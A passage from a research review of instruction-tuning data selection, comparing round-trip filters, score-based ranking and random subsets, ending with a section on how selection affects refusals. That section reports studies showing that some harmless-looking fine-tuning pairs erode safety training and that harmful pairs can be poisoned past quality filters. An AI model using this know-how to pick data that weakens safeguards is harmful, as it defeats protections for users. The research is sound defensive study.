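The full method won 12 of the 14 comparisons, but most of its lead on the chat and instruction-following tests came from the unfiltered data. On AlpacaEval, the Llama model trained on unfiltered *MAIN* pairs already beat the best competitor, Dog Instruct, by 4.05 points. The round-trip filter added 1.80 points, about 30% of the total lead. On prompt-level strict IFEval, the unfiltered pairs account for 2.59 points of the 3.40-point lead and the filter for 0.81.

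The two score-filtered models are stronger evidence for the same point. The Humpback model in this experiment had a win rate of 41.02%, while the model trained on *MAIN* pairs with a Humpback-style filter reached 55.26%, 14.2 points higher. Both used the same collection of web text, the same number of examples and a similar filter, and they differed mainly in how the reverse model was trained. Better instructions therefore seem to have mattered far more than the choice of filter, and the 5.85-point lead over Dog Instruct should not count as evidence for round-trip filtering.

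### Why Humpback found the opposite

Li and colleagues found that their 7B model improved as they added highly rated pairs, but not as they added unfiltered ones. In *MAIN*, the highly rated pairs did slightly worse than the unfiltered ones, but that result is too uncertain to conflict much with Li and colleagues' finding. If the two win rates are independent, the 95% interval for the effect of the score-based filter runs from a loss of 6.0 points to a gain of 3.7, so the filter may well have helped a little. The interval easily includes the 0.9-point gain that Nguyen and colleagues got by filtering pairs before rewriting them.

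The experiments also differed in most of the things that affect how useful a filter is.

| | Humpback | *MAIN* filter comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | ClueWeb, split at page headings | Falcon RefinedWeb |
| Instruction writer | Reverse model trained on seed data | Reverse model trained in alternating rounds |
| Rater | Retrained on its first selection | Tuned on seed data |
| Amount of training data | Many sizes, up to tens of thousands of pairs | 16,800 web pairs and 3,200 seed pairs |
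| Share of candidates kept | 8.3% | 3.3% |
| Model trained | LLaMA | Llama 2 |

The reverse model that writes the instructions is probably the most important of these. Li and colleagues attribute the poor results from unfiltered data to the uneven quality of web text and errors in the generated instructions. A better reverse model makes fewer instruction errors, so the filter has fewer bad pairs to remove. The 14-point advantage of *MAIN*'s instructions over Humpback's under similar filtering supports this explanation. The usefulness of a score-based filter could therefore depend heavily on the reverse model.

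The rater may explain some of the remaining difference. Humpback's second rater kept far more of the good pairs than its first, and *MAIN*'s rater resembles the first. Training set size also matters, because Li and colleagues saw the results from curated and unfiltered data diverge as they trained on more pairs, whereas Yang and colleagues compared the filters at one size. Seed pairs also make up 16% of the final *MAIN* training set. If the comparison sets contain them too, as seems likely, every model learned from the same 3,200 good examples, which would tend to narrow the gaps between models.

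Differences in web text seem less important, although no experiment has tested them directly. Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 3,200 filtered pairs from each of four sources. The win rates were 68.04% for ClueWeb, 67.92% and 67.21% for two parts of Dolma, and 66.83% for another web collection, C4. The gap between the highest and lowest is smaller than the standard error of a single win rate. But all the pairs had already passed a filter, so the experiment doesn't measure which source needs filtering most. It also did not include RefinedWeb.

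There is also a much larger discrepancy between the win rates in *MAIN* and those that Nguyen and colleagues reported. Their Llama-2-7B model fine-tuned on 12,800 filtered ClueWeb pairs had a win rate of 70.77% against text-davinci-003. The Humpback model in *MAIN*, with the same base model and opponent, scored almost 30 points lower. Nguyen and colleagues' own method scored 74.38% in their paper but 50.37% in *MAIN*. Even the best Llama model in *MAIN* would have ranked last among the 7B models that Nguyen and colleagues trained on nine different datasets.

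Several differences could contribute to this. Nguyen and colleagues used the pairs that Humpback's creators had selected, while Yang and colleagues applied the method to RefinedWeb themselves. In Nguyen and colleagues' own pipeline, a 70B model wrote the instructions and rated the pairs. They trained each 7B model for 600, 900 and 1,200 steps, reported the highest win rate, and used whichever of two test prompts gave the better average. Those choices raise the scores somewhat but are unlikely to explain 30 points.

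Win rates from the two papers are therefore not comparable, and the score-based filter in *MAIN* may not show the method at its best. This comparison gives a developer with a strong rater little reason to abandon it. The result is more relevant to someone who plans to use a small base model, tuned on a few thousand seed pairs, as the rater.

### Other tests of round-trip filtering

Yang and colleagues presented *MAIN* at a major language-processing conference in November 2025 and released their code. As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of the three-way comparison or a study that uses *MAIN* as a baseline.

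*CYCLE-INSTRUCT* provides the closest independent test. It trains Llama-3.1-8B on pairs with one original half and one that a model wrote. A model trained in the opposite direction reconstructs the original half from the generated one, and the filter compares the embeddings of the original and the reconstruction. It groups similar texts into 200 clusters and removes the worst 5% from each, so that it does not discard a whole subject or format.

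| Source of the pairs | Average score, unfiltered | Average score, filtered | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca with GPT-4 responses | 53.24 | 54.17 | +0.93 |
| Dolly | 51.07 | 51.00 | −0.07 |
| Medical questions | 63.0 | 63.6 | +0.6 |
| Open Assistant conversations | 51.72 | 51.98 | +0.26 |
| WikiHow articles | 50.62 | 51.07 | +0.45 |

The scores are averages over benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. Filtering helped on four of the five datasets, by less than a point each time, although the paper states that it improved every benchmark. About two thirds of the Alpaca gain came from CRASS, which tests counterfactual reasoning. The model trained on filtered data answered 212 of its 274 questions correctly, and the model trained on unfiltered data answered 205. Filtering also improved results on AlpacaEval.

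These results suggest that removing the worst reconstructions is fairly safe, but they are not a close check on *MAIN*, because dropping 5% of the pairs is much milder than dropping 97% and leaves most of the subjects and styles in place. The experiments also have no score-based filter, so they can't show whether a quality rating would have removed the same pairs or chosen better ones to remove.

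*CYCLE-INSTRUCT* gives some support to the broader idea that well-matched pairs make better training data. GPT-4o-mini rated the relevance of pairs generated by seven methods, and on each of the five datasets, methods with higher ratings tended to produce better models, with correlations from 0.65 to 0.90. But with only seven points per dataset, one unusual method can have a large effect on the correlation. *CYCLE-INSTRUCT*'s own method had the highest relevance rating on every dataset, and it also differed from the other six in how it was trained.

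## Why ranking by score can lose to random or unfiltered data

In *MAIN*, the score-based filter did slightly worse than no filter, although chance could explain the gap. Other researchers have compared selection methods with random subsets in many more settings, and the methods often did no better. A random subset can be hard to beat because it keeps the pool's mix of subjects and doesn't systematically favor one kind of response.

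### Tests on very large pools

In *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested six selection methods on two pools: OpenHermes 2.5, which has over a million pairs from 16 sources, and the English part of WildChat, which has more than 440,000 conversations between users and ChatGPT. They fine-tuned Qwen2-7B and Llama 3 8B on the 10,000 examples each method chose, and on five random samples of the same size.

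Of the six methods, IFD and SelectIT appeared in earlier comparisons or resemble methods that did. IFD favours pairs whose instruction helps least in predicting the response, and SelectIT has a model rate each pair. Cross-entropy selection takes the pairs with the highest total loss. LESS selects pairs that would change the model in the same way as a set of validation examples. The last two methods select for variety. DiverseEvol keeps adding pairs unlike those it has already chosen, and ZIP adds pairs that make the selection hard to compress. The table also shows a later test in which the researchers grouped similar pairs and took the longest from each group. Every figure averages six scores for reasoning, maths, coding, knowledge and instruction-following.

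| Training data | Qwen2, OpenHermes | Llama 3, OpenHermes | Qwen2, WildChat | Llama 3, WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, mean of five | 58.1 | 53.0 | 59.2 | 53.4 |
| Random, lowest to highest | 57.0–59.3 | 51.6–54.0 | 58.5–59.6 | 52.8–54.4 |
| LESS | 55.5 | 50.8 | 53.8 | 53.5 |
| IFD | 55.1 | 48.7 | 57.4 | 53.1 |
| SelectIT | 58.0 | 51.8 | 58.7 | 51.2 |
| Cross-entropy | 54.0 | 47.6 | 60.4 | 54.1 |
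| DiverseEvol | 59.6 | 53.5 | 59.7 | 52.1 |
| ZIP | 58.8 | 52.9 | 60.5 | 54.6 |
| Longest in each cluster | 58.2 | 56.2 | 58.6 | 55.5 |
| All the data | 59.7 | 57.2 | 61.7 | 54.6 |

A method no better or worse than random selection would beat all five random samples about one time in six, and lose to all five equally often. Over 24 comparisons, it would have about four such clear wins and four clear losses. The six methods had five clear wins and ten clear losses. DiverseEvol and ZIP together had four of the five wins, while LESS and IFD had three losses each.

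Xia and colleagues also report that no method was significantly better than random selection, with p-values from 0.30 to 0.92. This is weaker evidence than it looks because, by their description, the test pools scores from different benchmarks. A model may score 82% on maths and 37% on instruction-following, and differences that large would hide a gain of one or two points from better data. The spread of scores across the five random samples is a more useful guide.

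The researchers did not reproduce the methods exactly. They simplified DiverseEvol because the original calculation needed more than a terabyte of memory. LESS was designed for specific tasks, but they used a random sample of the pool as its validation set. They also left out ratings from stronger outside models because of the cost.

Diddee and Ippolito (2024), in *Chasing Random*, fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets, which held between 15,000 and 196,000 pairs. They chose the pairs by ChatGPT's ratings (as in AlpaGasus), the DEITA method, IFD or response length, or at random. GPT-4 compared each model's AlpacaEval answers with those of a model trained on the same number of random pairs. Only DEITA consistently beat random selection, and its lead shrank when the selection grew from 5,000 pairs to 10,000. When the pairs came from Dolly, IFD was the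 best method at 5,000 pairs and the worst at 10,000.

Some of these reversals may be noise, since the win rates come from 300 AlpacaEval prompts, and a win rate near 50% on that many prompts has a margin of error of almost 6 points either way. But the ranking of methods also depended on the benchmark. Random selection came last on MMLU but was competitive on a wider set of knowledge and reasoning tests. At the largest selection size, the methods that did well on AlpacaEval tended to do slightly worse on IFEval. On LLMBar, which tests whether a model can recognise the response that follows an instruction, training on the full dataset beat every subset.

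The rankings did contain some information. Diddee and Ippolito also trained models on random samples of the pairs that no method had selected, and these models did worse than the others in most tests. Their ordinary random samples may also have been at a slight disadvantage, because on every dataset except Dolly they redrew any sample that shared more than 30% of its pairs with a method's selection. If the methods pick good pairs, that rule removes some of the better random samples.

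Selecting data could also cost more than it saved. Diddee and Ippolito estimated that fine-tuning on all of Alpaca cost about $16 in rented computing time. Choosing a subset cost $13 with ChatGPT's ratings, $34 with DEITA and $111 with IFD computed by a 7-billion-parameter model. Computing IFD with GPT-2 would be much cheaper.

### A method that won on millions of pairs

In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) selected from the 5.8 million pairs from which the makers of the Tülu 2 models had drawn their training data. They chose 10,000 pairs for each of seven tests, once from a subset of 200,000 pairs and once from the whole pool, and fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on them. IFD selection averaged 38.7 with the small pool and 35.8 with the large one, and selecting the pairs with the highest perplexity averaged 34.2 and 30.4. Both methods did worse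 than random selection with equal numbers from each source, which averaged 42.2 and 41.1.

Ranking by score can work worse on a larger pool because it selects pairs with more extreme scores, which are often odd in some way. With 5.8 million candidates, the selected pairs are the top 0.17% instead of the top 5%. A larger pool also contains more excellent pairs, which should help a good ranking, and the DEITA scorer did better when it chose from more pairs. The harm therefore depends on which pairs a particular scorer ranks highest.

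One method, RDS+, improved from 46.4 to 50.5. It starts with a few dozen to a few hundred example tasks, called queries. The model to be trained processes each query and each candidate pair, and RDS+ averages the model's internal representations to make an embedding of each. It then cycles through the queries, each time selecting the remaining pair most similar to the current query. In a second experiment, the researchers chose one set of 326,000 pairs to cover all seven tests.

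| How the pairs were chosen | Average of seven tests | AlpacaEval | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 44.5 | 33.9 | 81.5 |
| At random, balanced by source | 47.5 | 43.2 | 87.9 |
| Highest perplexity | 36.6 | 5.6 | 80.3 |
| IFD | 35.7 | 57.4 | 17.0 |
| By people, for Tülu 2 | 49.5 | 54.4 | 86.9 |
| RDS+, queries like the tests | 50.9 | 45.6 | 89.0 |
| RDS+, queries from WildChat | 47.8 | 39.3 | 87.3 |
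| RDS+, queries from Arena Hard | 50.4 | 59.4 | 81.3 |

Training on the 6% of pairs that RDS+ selected matched training on the whole pool. But RDS+ had information that the other rankings lacked, because its queries resembled the test questions. With ordinary user requests from WildChat as queries, it beat balanced random selection by only 0.3 points. Queries from Arena Hard, a set of difficult chat requests, worked well on the first pool. On the newer Tülu 3 pool, however, a Llama 3.1 model trained on the pairs selected with those queries averaged 67.3, against 74.7 for balanced random selection and 76.1 for RDS+ with test-like queries. RDS+ measures relevance to a chosen set of tasks, so its success is not evidence for ranking by quality.

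### Recent methods that beat the full dataset

Several newer methods outperform training on all the data, but not every study compared them with a random subset of the same size. Fu and colleagues did so when they tested T-SHIRT, their refinement of IFD, on a version of Alpaca with GPT-4 responses. Each method kept 5% of the 52,000 pairs.

| Training pairs | Llama 3.1 8B, eight tests | Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | Qwen 2.5 7B, eight tests | Qwen 2.5 7B, GSM8K |
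|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 42.2 | 32.8 | 52.5 | 77.1 |
| Random | 43.0 | 30.7 | 49.7 | 33.1 |
| Longest responses | 46.8 | 51.3 | 56.9 | 84.6 |
| DEITA | 45.6 | 45.9 | 56.0 | 82.8 |
| IFD | 46.9 | 51.6 | 56.8 | 86.5 |
| T-SHIRT | 47.7 | 53.8 | 57.5 | 87.2 |

T-SHIRT beat random selection by 4.7 points with Llama and 7.8 with Qwen. Much of this came from GSM8K, a test of school maths problems, on which the Qwen model trained on random pairs scored 33%. Training on the full dataset had given 77%, so it seems unlikely that the model lost most of its arithmetic ability by training on a random twentieth of the same data. It may have given its answers in a format that the scoring program missed. On the other seven tests, T-SHIRT's lead was 2.1 points with Llama and 1.2 with Qwen. Selecting the longest responses, which needs no scoring model, achieved about four fifths of T-SHIRT's overall gain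 with Llama and nine tenths with Qwen. Fu and colleagues also tested T-SHIRT on the larger Magpie dataset, but did not compare it with a random subset there.

Mirza, Weber and Küch (2025), in *Stratified Selective Sampling for Instruction Tuning with Dedicated Scoring Strategy*, chose 100,000 examples from a pool of 707,000. They sorted the instructions into seven types and used different quality scorers for different types. For example, one model checked each step of a maths solution, and another reviewed code. For requests with explicit requirements, the score depended on how many the response met. They multiplied the quality score by a difficulty score, which predicted how likely an average model was to fail the task. They then took the highest-scoring example from each cluster of similar ones, with a fixed share for each type.

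This selection beat both a random selection of equal size and the full pool on average over five models and 13 benchmarks, although two of the models did better when trained on the full pool. On MT-Bench, the selection only tied with random data. This is the strongest result here for a method that uses quality scores, but the scores were only one part of the method.

Han and Huang reported in 2026 that training on 10% of a dataset, chosen by how well each pair worked as a demonstration in a prompt, beat training on all of it. A judge compared answers after each kind of training, and the winning score, where 1 means equal, was between 1.17 and 1.31 across two datasets and two models. Every other selection method they tried also beat the full dataset, including IFD, which scored between 1.19 and 1.29. Their main comparisons include no random subset, so having less data may account for part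 of the gain. Fu and colleagues' results make this plausible. On one of the same datasets, the GPT-4 version of Alpaca, they found that a random 5% did slightly better than the whole dataset with Llama. With Qwen, the random subset did worse overall but better on the two tests that used a judge.

### Rating errors and ties

Random rating errors make a filter less useful, but they don't make it worse than random selection. Suppose quality and ratings both follow a bell curve, and the developer keeps the top-rated 10% of pairs. If the ratings were perfect, the selected pairs would be 1.75 standard deviations above average in quality. If the correlation between ratings and quality were only 0.3, they would be about 0.5 standard deviations above average, and if it were zero, they would be average.

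Random errors in the scores can explain why a filter doesn't help, but not why it reliably does worse than random selection. In the DEITA experiments, training on the pairs that ChatGPT rated highest gave worse results than training on random pairs, in both pools. Unless that was chance, the ratings must have favoured some trait that hurts training, or the selected pairs must have been too similar.

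When few pairs deserve a top score, rating errors can make most of the top ratings wrong. Suppose 100 of 1,000 pairs deserve a 5 and the rest deserve a 3. If the rater gives a 5 to 80% of the pairs that deserve it and to 10% of those that don't, 80 good pairs and 90 mediocre ones receive a 5, so fewer than half of the top ratings are right. DS², a method by Jinlong Pang and colleagues, tries to correct such errors. According to Fu and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini first rates the pairs. DS² then estimates a transition matrix, which gives the probability that a pair with a given true score receives each possible rating, and selects pairs for both quality and variety.

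The matrix shows how common the errors are, but not which of the 170 pairs are mediocre, so any useful correction needs more information about each pair. In Fu and colleagues' tests, DS² averaged 45.5 with Llama and 55.9 with Qwen, beating random selection but not DEITA. They didn't test DS² without the correction, so the results don't show how much the correction contributed.

Coarse rating scales add another kind of error because they leave many pairs tied. If a rater gives the top score to 30% of 500,000 pairs and the developer wants 10,000, the scores provide no basis for choosing among the 150,000 tied pairs. A program that sorts by score may take them in file order, and if the file lists one source after another, the whole selection could come from the first source. Choosing at random among the tied pairs avoids that, but the selection is then only a random sample of the top-scoring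 pairs.

SelectIT deals with both ties and random errors. The rating model gives each whole score from 1 to 5 a probability, and SelectIT multiplies the likeliest score by the average gap between its probability and the others. If a 4 has a probability of 0.6 and the others 0.1 each, the result is 4 × 0.5 = 2.0. If the 4 has a probability of 0.9 and the others 0.025 each, it is 4 × 0.875 = 3.5. An ordinary rating would be 4 in both cases. SelectIT then averages the results over several wordings of the rating prompt and marks down pairs whose scores vary.

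In Xia and colleagues' experiments, SelectIT still scored below the random average in all four settings, though only barely in one, so its finer and steadier ratings were not enough to beat random selection. The raters had at most 8 billion parameters, and a stronger rater might have done better.

### Length and style

Many scores depend heavily on length. Mirza and colleagues found that DEITA's complexity scorer strongly favours long texts. Xia and colleagues describe cross-entropy selection as picking long responses to simple instructions. IFD tends to select short instructions, and those it selected from OpenHermes averaged 42 tokens.

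A preference for long responses can sometimes help. In Fu and colleagues' tests, training on the longest responses instead of random pairs raised AlpacaEval 2 scores even after the correction for length, from 8.1% to 11.9% with Llama and from 16.5% to 19.2% with Qwen. The judge's bias toward long answers therefore probably doesn't explain the whole gain, and the extra training text may also help. But the benefit depends on the model. When Xia and colleagues selected the longest pairs from each cluster, Llama 3 scored 3.2 and 2.2 points above the random average on the two pools, while Qwen2 scored 0.1 above it on one and 0.6 below it on the other.

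The results of Ivison and colleagues show most clearly how preferring one style can do harm. In their experiment with 326,000 pairs, IFD selection scored 14 points higher than balanced random selection on AlpacaEval, but almost 12 points lower on average across all seven tests. The losses came from two reading comprehension tests. On SQuAD, where the answer is a short phrase from a passage, IFD selection scored 17.0 and random selection scored 87.9. On TyDi QA, which has questions in several languages, they scored 39.5 and 50.7. Both methods averaged 38.8 on the other five tests.

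IFD selection made the model better at chat and much worse at giving short answers. Ivison and colleagues link the high chat score to IFD's tendency to select data written by GPT models, which raises AlpacaEval scores. A developer who tested only on AlpacaEval would have concluded that IFD clearly beat random selection. Selecting with Arena Hard queries had a similar effect on the Tülu 3 pool. RDS+ reached its highest AlpacaEval score, 84.5, but scored 66.3 on SQuAD, compared with 87.4 for balanced random data.

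### Scores that don't measure training value

A quality rating measures how good a response is, whereas the developer wants to know how much training on it would improve the model. Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2025), in *Train on Validation (ToV)*, write down what that improvement depends on. Let θ be the model's parameters and ℓ(θ, x) its loss on a training pair x. One step of training on x, with learning rate η, changes the parameters to

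$$\theta_x = \theta - \eta \nabla \ell(\theta, x)$$

The gradient ∇ℓ records how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly. For a small step, the loss on some target example z falls by about

$$\ell(\theta, z) - \ell(\theta_x, z) \approx \eta \, \langle \nabla \ell(\theta, z), \nabla \ell(\theta, x) \rangle$$

The right-hand side is large when training on x and training on z would push the parameters in the same direction. If the model already predicts a perfect response with confidence, the gradient is near zero and training on that response barely changes the model. A flawed response can be valuable if it teaches a format or skill the model lacks. An example's value also depends on the target, but a quality rating reflects neither the target nor the model.

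The expression stays the same if x and z are swapped, so Jain and colleagues can avoid computing a separate gradient for every pair. They train the model briefly on a small set of target examples, then pick the candidate pairs whose loss changes most. In tests with Llama 3 8B, models trained on half these pairs and half random ones generally had lower loss on the target data than models trained only on random pairs.

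LESS estimates the same kind of value from gradients, and its results depend on the choice of target. It beat balanced random selection by 44.2 to 42.2 in Ivison and colleagues' experiment with 200,000 candidates, which used a separate set of target examples for each test. When the target was a random sample of the pool, LESS scored below the random average in three of Xia and colleagues' four settings. General-purpose fine-tuning has no single target, so a method that estimates training value well for one task can still choose a poor general dataset.

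An example's difficulty is also only loosely related to its usefulness as a demonstration. Han and Huang found correlations of 0.39 and 0.26 between instruction-following difficulty (IFD) and usefulness over two whole datasets, although they call the relationship negative in their abstract.

### Loss of variety

Even an accurate estimate of each pair's value can produce a poor selection, because the model learns similar things from similar pairs. If two high-scoring pairs are nearly identical, training on one removes much of the benefit of the other, but both keep their high scores in the ranking.

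Strict ranking also magnifies small differences in average score between subjects. Suppose half of a pool is maths and half is creative writing, and scores follow a bell curve within each. If maths scores average half a standard deviation higher, maths makes up about 60% of the kept pairs when the developer keeps the top half, and about 78% when the developer keeps the top 2%.

Xia and colleagues tested whether restoring variety would help. They grouped OpenHermes into clusters and took the highest-scoring pairs from each cluster instead of from the whole pool.

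| Score | Qwen2, whole pool | Qwen2, by cluster | Llama 3, whole pool | Llama 3, by cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LESS | 55.5 | 56.4 | 50.8 | 51.3 |
| IFD | 55.1 | 54.6 | 48.7 | 51.1 |
| SelectIT | 58.0 | 58.0 | 51.8 | 51.6 |
| Cross-entropy | 54.0 | 57.2 | 47.6 | 52.5 |

Clustering clearly helped cross-entropy selection with both models and IFD with Llama 3, and made little difference elsewhere. With Qwen2, the whole gain for cross-entropy came from maths, where the score rose from 55% to 81% while the other five scores fell slightly. The original ranking had apparently left out something the model needed for maths problems. Even with clustering, all eight results remained below the random averages of 58.1 and 53.0, so loss of variety can explain only part of the problem.

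A random sample can also have a poor mix of sources. Most of the Tülu 2 pool comes from two sources, FLAN and Open Orca. When Ivison and colleagues sampled 326,000 pairs with equal numbers from each source, the average score was 3 points higher than with an ordinary random sample, and the AlpacaEval score was 9 points higher. On the Tülu 3 pool, balancing the sources made almost no difference to the average score.

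Mirza and colleagues found a case where restoring balance did not help. They built a skewed pool of 366,000 examples, about 96% from two types of task, and chose 25,000. Their method gave a much more even mix than random selection did, but the random subset scored slightly higher, though not significantly. Balancing the types may have forced their method to take weaker examples from the rare ones. The DEITA method made the skew worse despite its similarity check. The study tested only one kind of skew.

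*Train on Validation* tests the variety explanation more directly. Jain and colleagues chose up to 8,192 pairs from pools of about 37,000, in five setups that combined data from Slim Orca and two versions of Alpaca. In each setup, they compared a selection of only the highest-scoring pairs with one in which half the pairs were random. The half-random selection led to lower loss in three setups and higher loss in the other two.

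Mixing random pairs with top-scoring ones did not help consistently, which suggests that a lack of variety is not always the main problem. One of the mix's wins came when the pool and the target data were both from Slim Orca. Random pairs were well suited to the target in that setup, so replacing half of the top-scoring pairs with them did little harm. The top-scoring pairs alone did better than the mix in the two setups where the target was Slim Orca and the pool included Alpaca.

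Jain and colleagues recognise that the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety. Each score estimates the benefit of adding a pair to a random training set, so the scores may be less accurate when the set contains no random pairs. The random half could therefore help by keeping the scores accurate as well as by adding variety. The researchers had also taken equal numbers of high-scoring pairs from each of ten length groups, because their scores favoured short examples, so even the selections without random pairs varied more in length than a simple ranking would have.

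### Response length relative to the prompt

Length affects both what a score selects and how much text the model trains on, which makes its effect hard to isolate when selections have equal numbers of pairs. Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026), in *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, compared groups with equal numbers of tokens instead. They tested four properties of a pair:

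- Length is the total number of tokens in the prompt and response.
- Response ratio is the number of response tokens divided by the number of prompt tokens.
- Semantic density is higher when the response uses rarer words.
- Alignment is the similarity between an embedding of the prompt and an embedding of the response.

For each property, the researchers sorted the pairs from lowest to highest and cut the list into three bins, each with about a third of the tokens. They fine-tuned a separate model on each bin. With four properties, three bins, two datasets and two base models (Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B), this took 48 training runs. The datasets were 10% samples of Natural Instructions and FLAN, with about 275,000 examples each. At twelve points in each run, they measured perplexity on held-out examples and had Claude Sonnet 5 grade the model's answers to 100 held-out prompts.

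Response ratio was the most consistent predictor. The bin with the highest ratios led to the lowest perplexity in every combination of model and dataset. Its answers also received some of the higher grades, although the grades for different bins overlapped heavily. Alignment looked useful on Natural Instructions but not on FLAN, where the middle bin did best.

The researchers then checked which alignment bins contained the pairs with the highest response ratios.

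| Alignment bin | Share of high-ratio pairs, Natural Instructions | Share of high-ratio pairs, FLAN |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 18.9% | 30.9% |
| Middle | 32.4% | 49.2% |
| Highest | 48.7% | 20.0% |

In both datasets, the best-performing alignment bin also had the most pairs with a high response ratio. Necula and colleagues ran 24 more training runs to find out which property mattered. When they removed the high-ratio pairs from FLAN and sorted the rest by alignment again, the middle bin no longer rivalled the top one with Qwen. When they instead removed the best-aligned pairs and sorted by response ratio, the results barely changed. Alignment still seemed to carry some information, but response ratio explained why its middle bin had done so well on FLAN. Response ratio did not explain why the top bin for semantic density also failed to do best on that dataset.

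Two examples from FLAN show what the ratio measures. In one, the instruction is to write a positive Yelp review, and the response is a full review. In the other, the instruction is to identify the sentiment of a long review, and the response is the single word "positive". Both pairs could score well on an embedding comparison because the instruction and response match in subject, but the model can learn far more from the first.

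The high-ratio models may have done better because they trained on perhaps ten times as much response text, rather than because each response token was more useful. The bins had equal numbers of tokens in total, but not equal numbers of response tokens, which provide most of the training signal. In the high-ratio bin of FLAN, the median prompt had 44 tokens and the median response had 24.5, so about 36% of a typical pair was response. In the other two bins, the median prompt had 113.5 tokens and the median response had 3, so the response made up less than 3%. Under either explanation, a developer who pays by the token still benefits from using high-ratio data.

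The experiment also used only one random seed per run and had no randomly chosen bin for comparison. If the perplexity measure gave every held-out token equal weight, long answers would dominate it, which would favour models trained on long answers. Many FLAN and Natural Instructions tasks have answers of only a few tokens, so the ratio may matter less in a chat dataset where nearly every response is long.

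When a consistency filter appears to help, the benefit may come from the amount of response text in the kept pairs rather than from how well they match. A developer can check this by comparing the response ratios of kept and discarded pairs, and by adding a random baseline with the same spread of ratios as the filtered subset. The same check applies when a filter appears to do harm. A likelihood check would readily keep the pair with the one-word answer, because "positive" is easy to predict from an enthusiastic review. A filter that kept many such pairs could lose to random selection even if every pair matched perfectly.

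Necula and colleagues tested only embedding similarity, which mostly reflects shared subject matter and can be high for a good answer to a different question. A round-trip filter tests for a closer match, so the weak results for alignment on FLAN do not apply to it.

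## What filtering does to refusals, truthfulness and misaligned behaviour

Yang and colleagues did not test whether their models refuse harmful requests, so *MAIN* does not show whether round-trip filtering makes a model more or less likely to help someone do harm. No published study appears to have tested how any other round-trip filter affects refusals either. There is better evidence on which training pairs weaken refusals and whether removing them helps.

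The closest test of a likelihood check is of Superfiltering, which ranks pairs by IFD. In *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran it and other quality filters on data that included openly harmful pairs. The filters removed many of those pairs, but on one dataset Superfiltering removed an even larger share of the harmless pairs, so the harmful share of the remaining data rose. IFD selection keeps the weaker matches, so this result is little evidence about a filter that keeps the strongest ones.

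### Harmful requests and refusals in a consistency check

A detailed answer to a harmful request easily passes a consistency check, as the lock-picking guide did, but a refusal may do worse. This is an inference from how the filters work, not a published result.

A round-trip filter that compares the original instruction with one reconstructed from the response will reject a pair whose response is "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." This refusal would suit a request to forge a prescription, break into a flat or write a threatening letter, so the original request can't be reconstructed from it.

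The outcome is less certain when the filter compares responses, as in *MAIN*. The reverse model might invent a different harmful request, and the forward model might refuse it in nearly the same words, so the pair would pass despite the wrong instruction. This can happen only if the forward model has learned to refuse, and the one in *MAIN* may have seen few refusals in its seed data. The candidates in *MAIN* were also web passages, which are rarely refusals, so the problem would mostly arise if someone used the filter on a chat dataset.

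In a likelihood check, including the request mainly lowers the loss on the first word or two of a refusal. Suppose a refusal has ten tokens. Without the request, the first token has a loss of 5.0 nats, and the other nine have losses of 0.3 each because they complete a stock phrase. With the request, the first token's loss drops to 0.5 and the others stay the same. The average loss falls from 0.77 to 0.32, so the IRA is 0.45. A compliant answer full of details from the request could easily reach 1.0, so a filter that keeps the highest values would keep the compliant answer and drop the refusal.

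A refusal that names the request and suggests calling a locksmith should score better than a generic one on either kind of check. Consistency filters would therefore tend to keep specific refusals and remove generic ones. If most refusals in a dataset are generic, the filtered data may contain too few refusals to teach the model when to refuse.

### Harmless-looking pairs that weaken refusals

Fine-tuning on ordinary pairs can also undo a model's earlier safety training. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) summarises two 2024 studies that showed this. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on popular datasets such as Alpaca and Dolly could weaken a model's safeguards even when nobody intended it. The second study, by He and colleagues, traced the damage to a small part of the data. They selected 100 harmless pairs whose gradients resembled those of harmful answers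 and differed from those of safe ones. A model fine-tuned on these pairs had an attack success rate above 70%, compared with 13% for a model fine-tuned on 100 random pairs. Many of the selected pairs were lists, bullet points or maths questions.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataShield*, looked for the cause by comparing Llama 3's internal activations on harmful prompts before and after fine-tuning on harmless data. After fine-tuning, harmful and harmless prompts were still clearly separable, but the activations had moved in the direction associated with complying. They conclude that the model still recognises a harmful request but has become more inclined to answer whatever a user asks.

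They also compared the 1,000 Dolly pairs that pushed models most towards compliance with the 1,000 that pushed them least. The high-risk pairs had longer responses and included more brainstorming and open-ended questions. The low-risk pairs were mostly classification, information extraction and questions about a given passage.

IFD selection splits Alpaca in a similar way, favouring stories, lists and explanations over editing and classification. If the pattern in Dolly is general, IFD selection would raise the share of riskier pairs. A filter that keeps the best matches might raise the share of safer ones, which would offset some of the harm from losing refusals. No one appears to have tested either prediction.

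Some of the supposedly harmless pairs are mildly harmful. In one high-risk Dolly pair, the user asks how to fool a parent by pretending to be ill, and the response explains how to fake a fever with a thermometer and a lightbulb. Zhang and colleagues also ranked pairs with Llama Guard, a classifier for unsafe content, and fine-tuned Llama 3 on the 1,000 ranked riskiest. The table shows how often the resulting models complied with the direct harmful requests in the DirectHarm4 set.

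| 1,000 pairs used for fine-tuning | Dolly | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 37.0% | 36.8% |
| Riskiest by Llama Guard | 82.5% | 43.8% |
| Riskiest by DataShield | 91.0% | 63.8% |

With Llama 3, the content classifier found most of the risk in Dolly but much less of it in Alpaca. It also worked less well on Dolly with Llama 3.1, where the rate was 40.8% for the pairs it selected and 84.8% for those DataShield selected. A content filter is therefore a useful first step, but it will miss many damaging pairs.

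### Answer style and reward models

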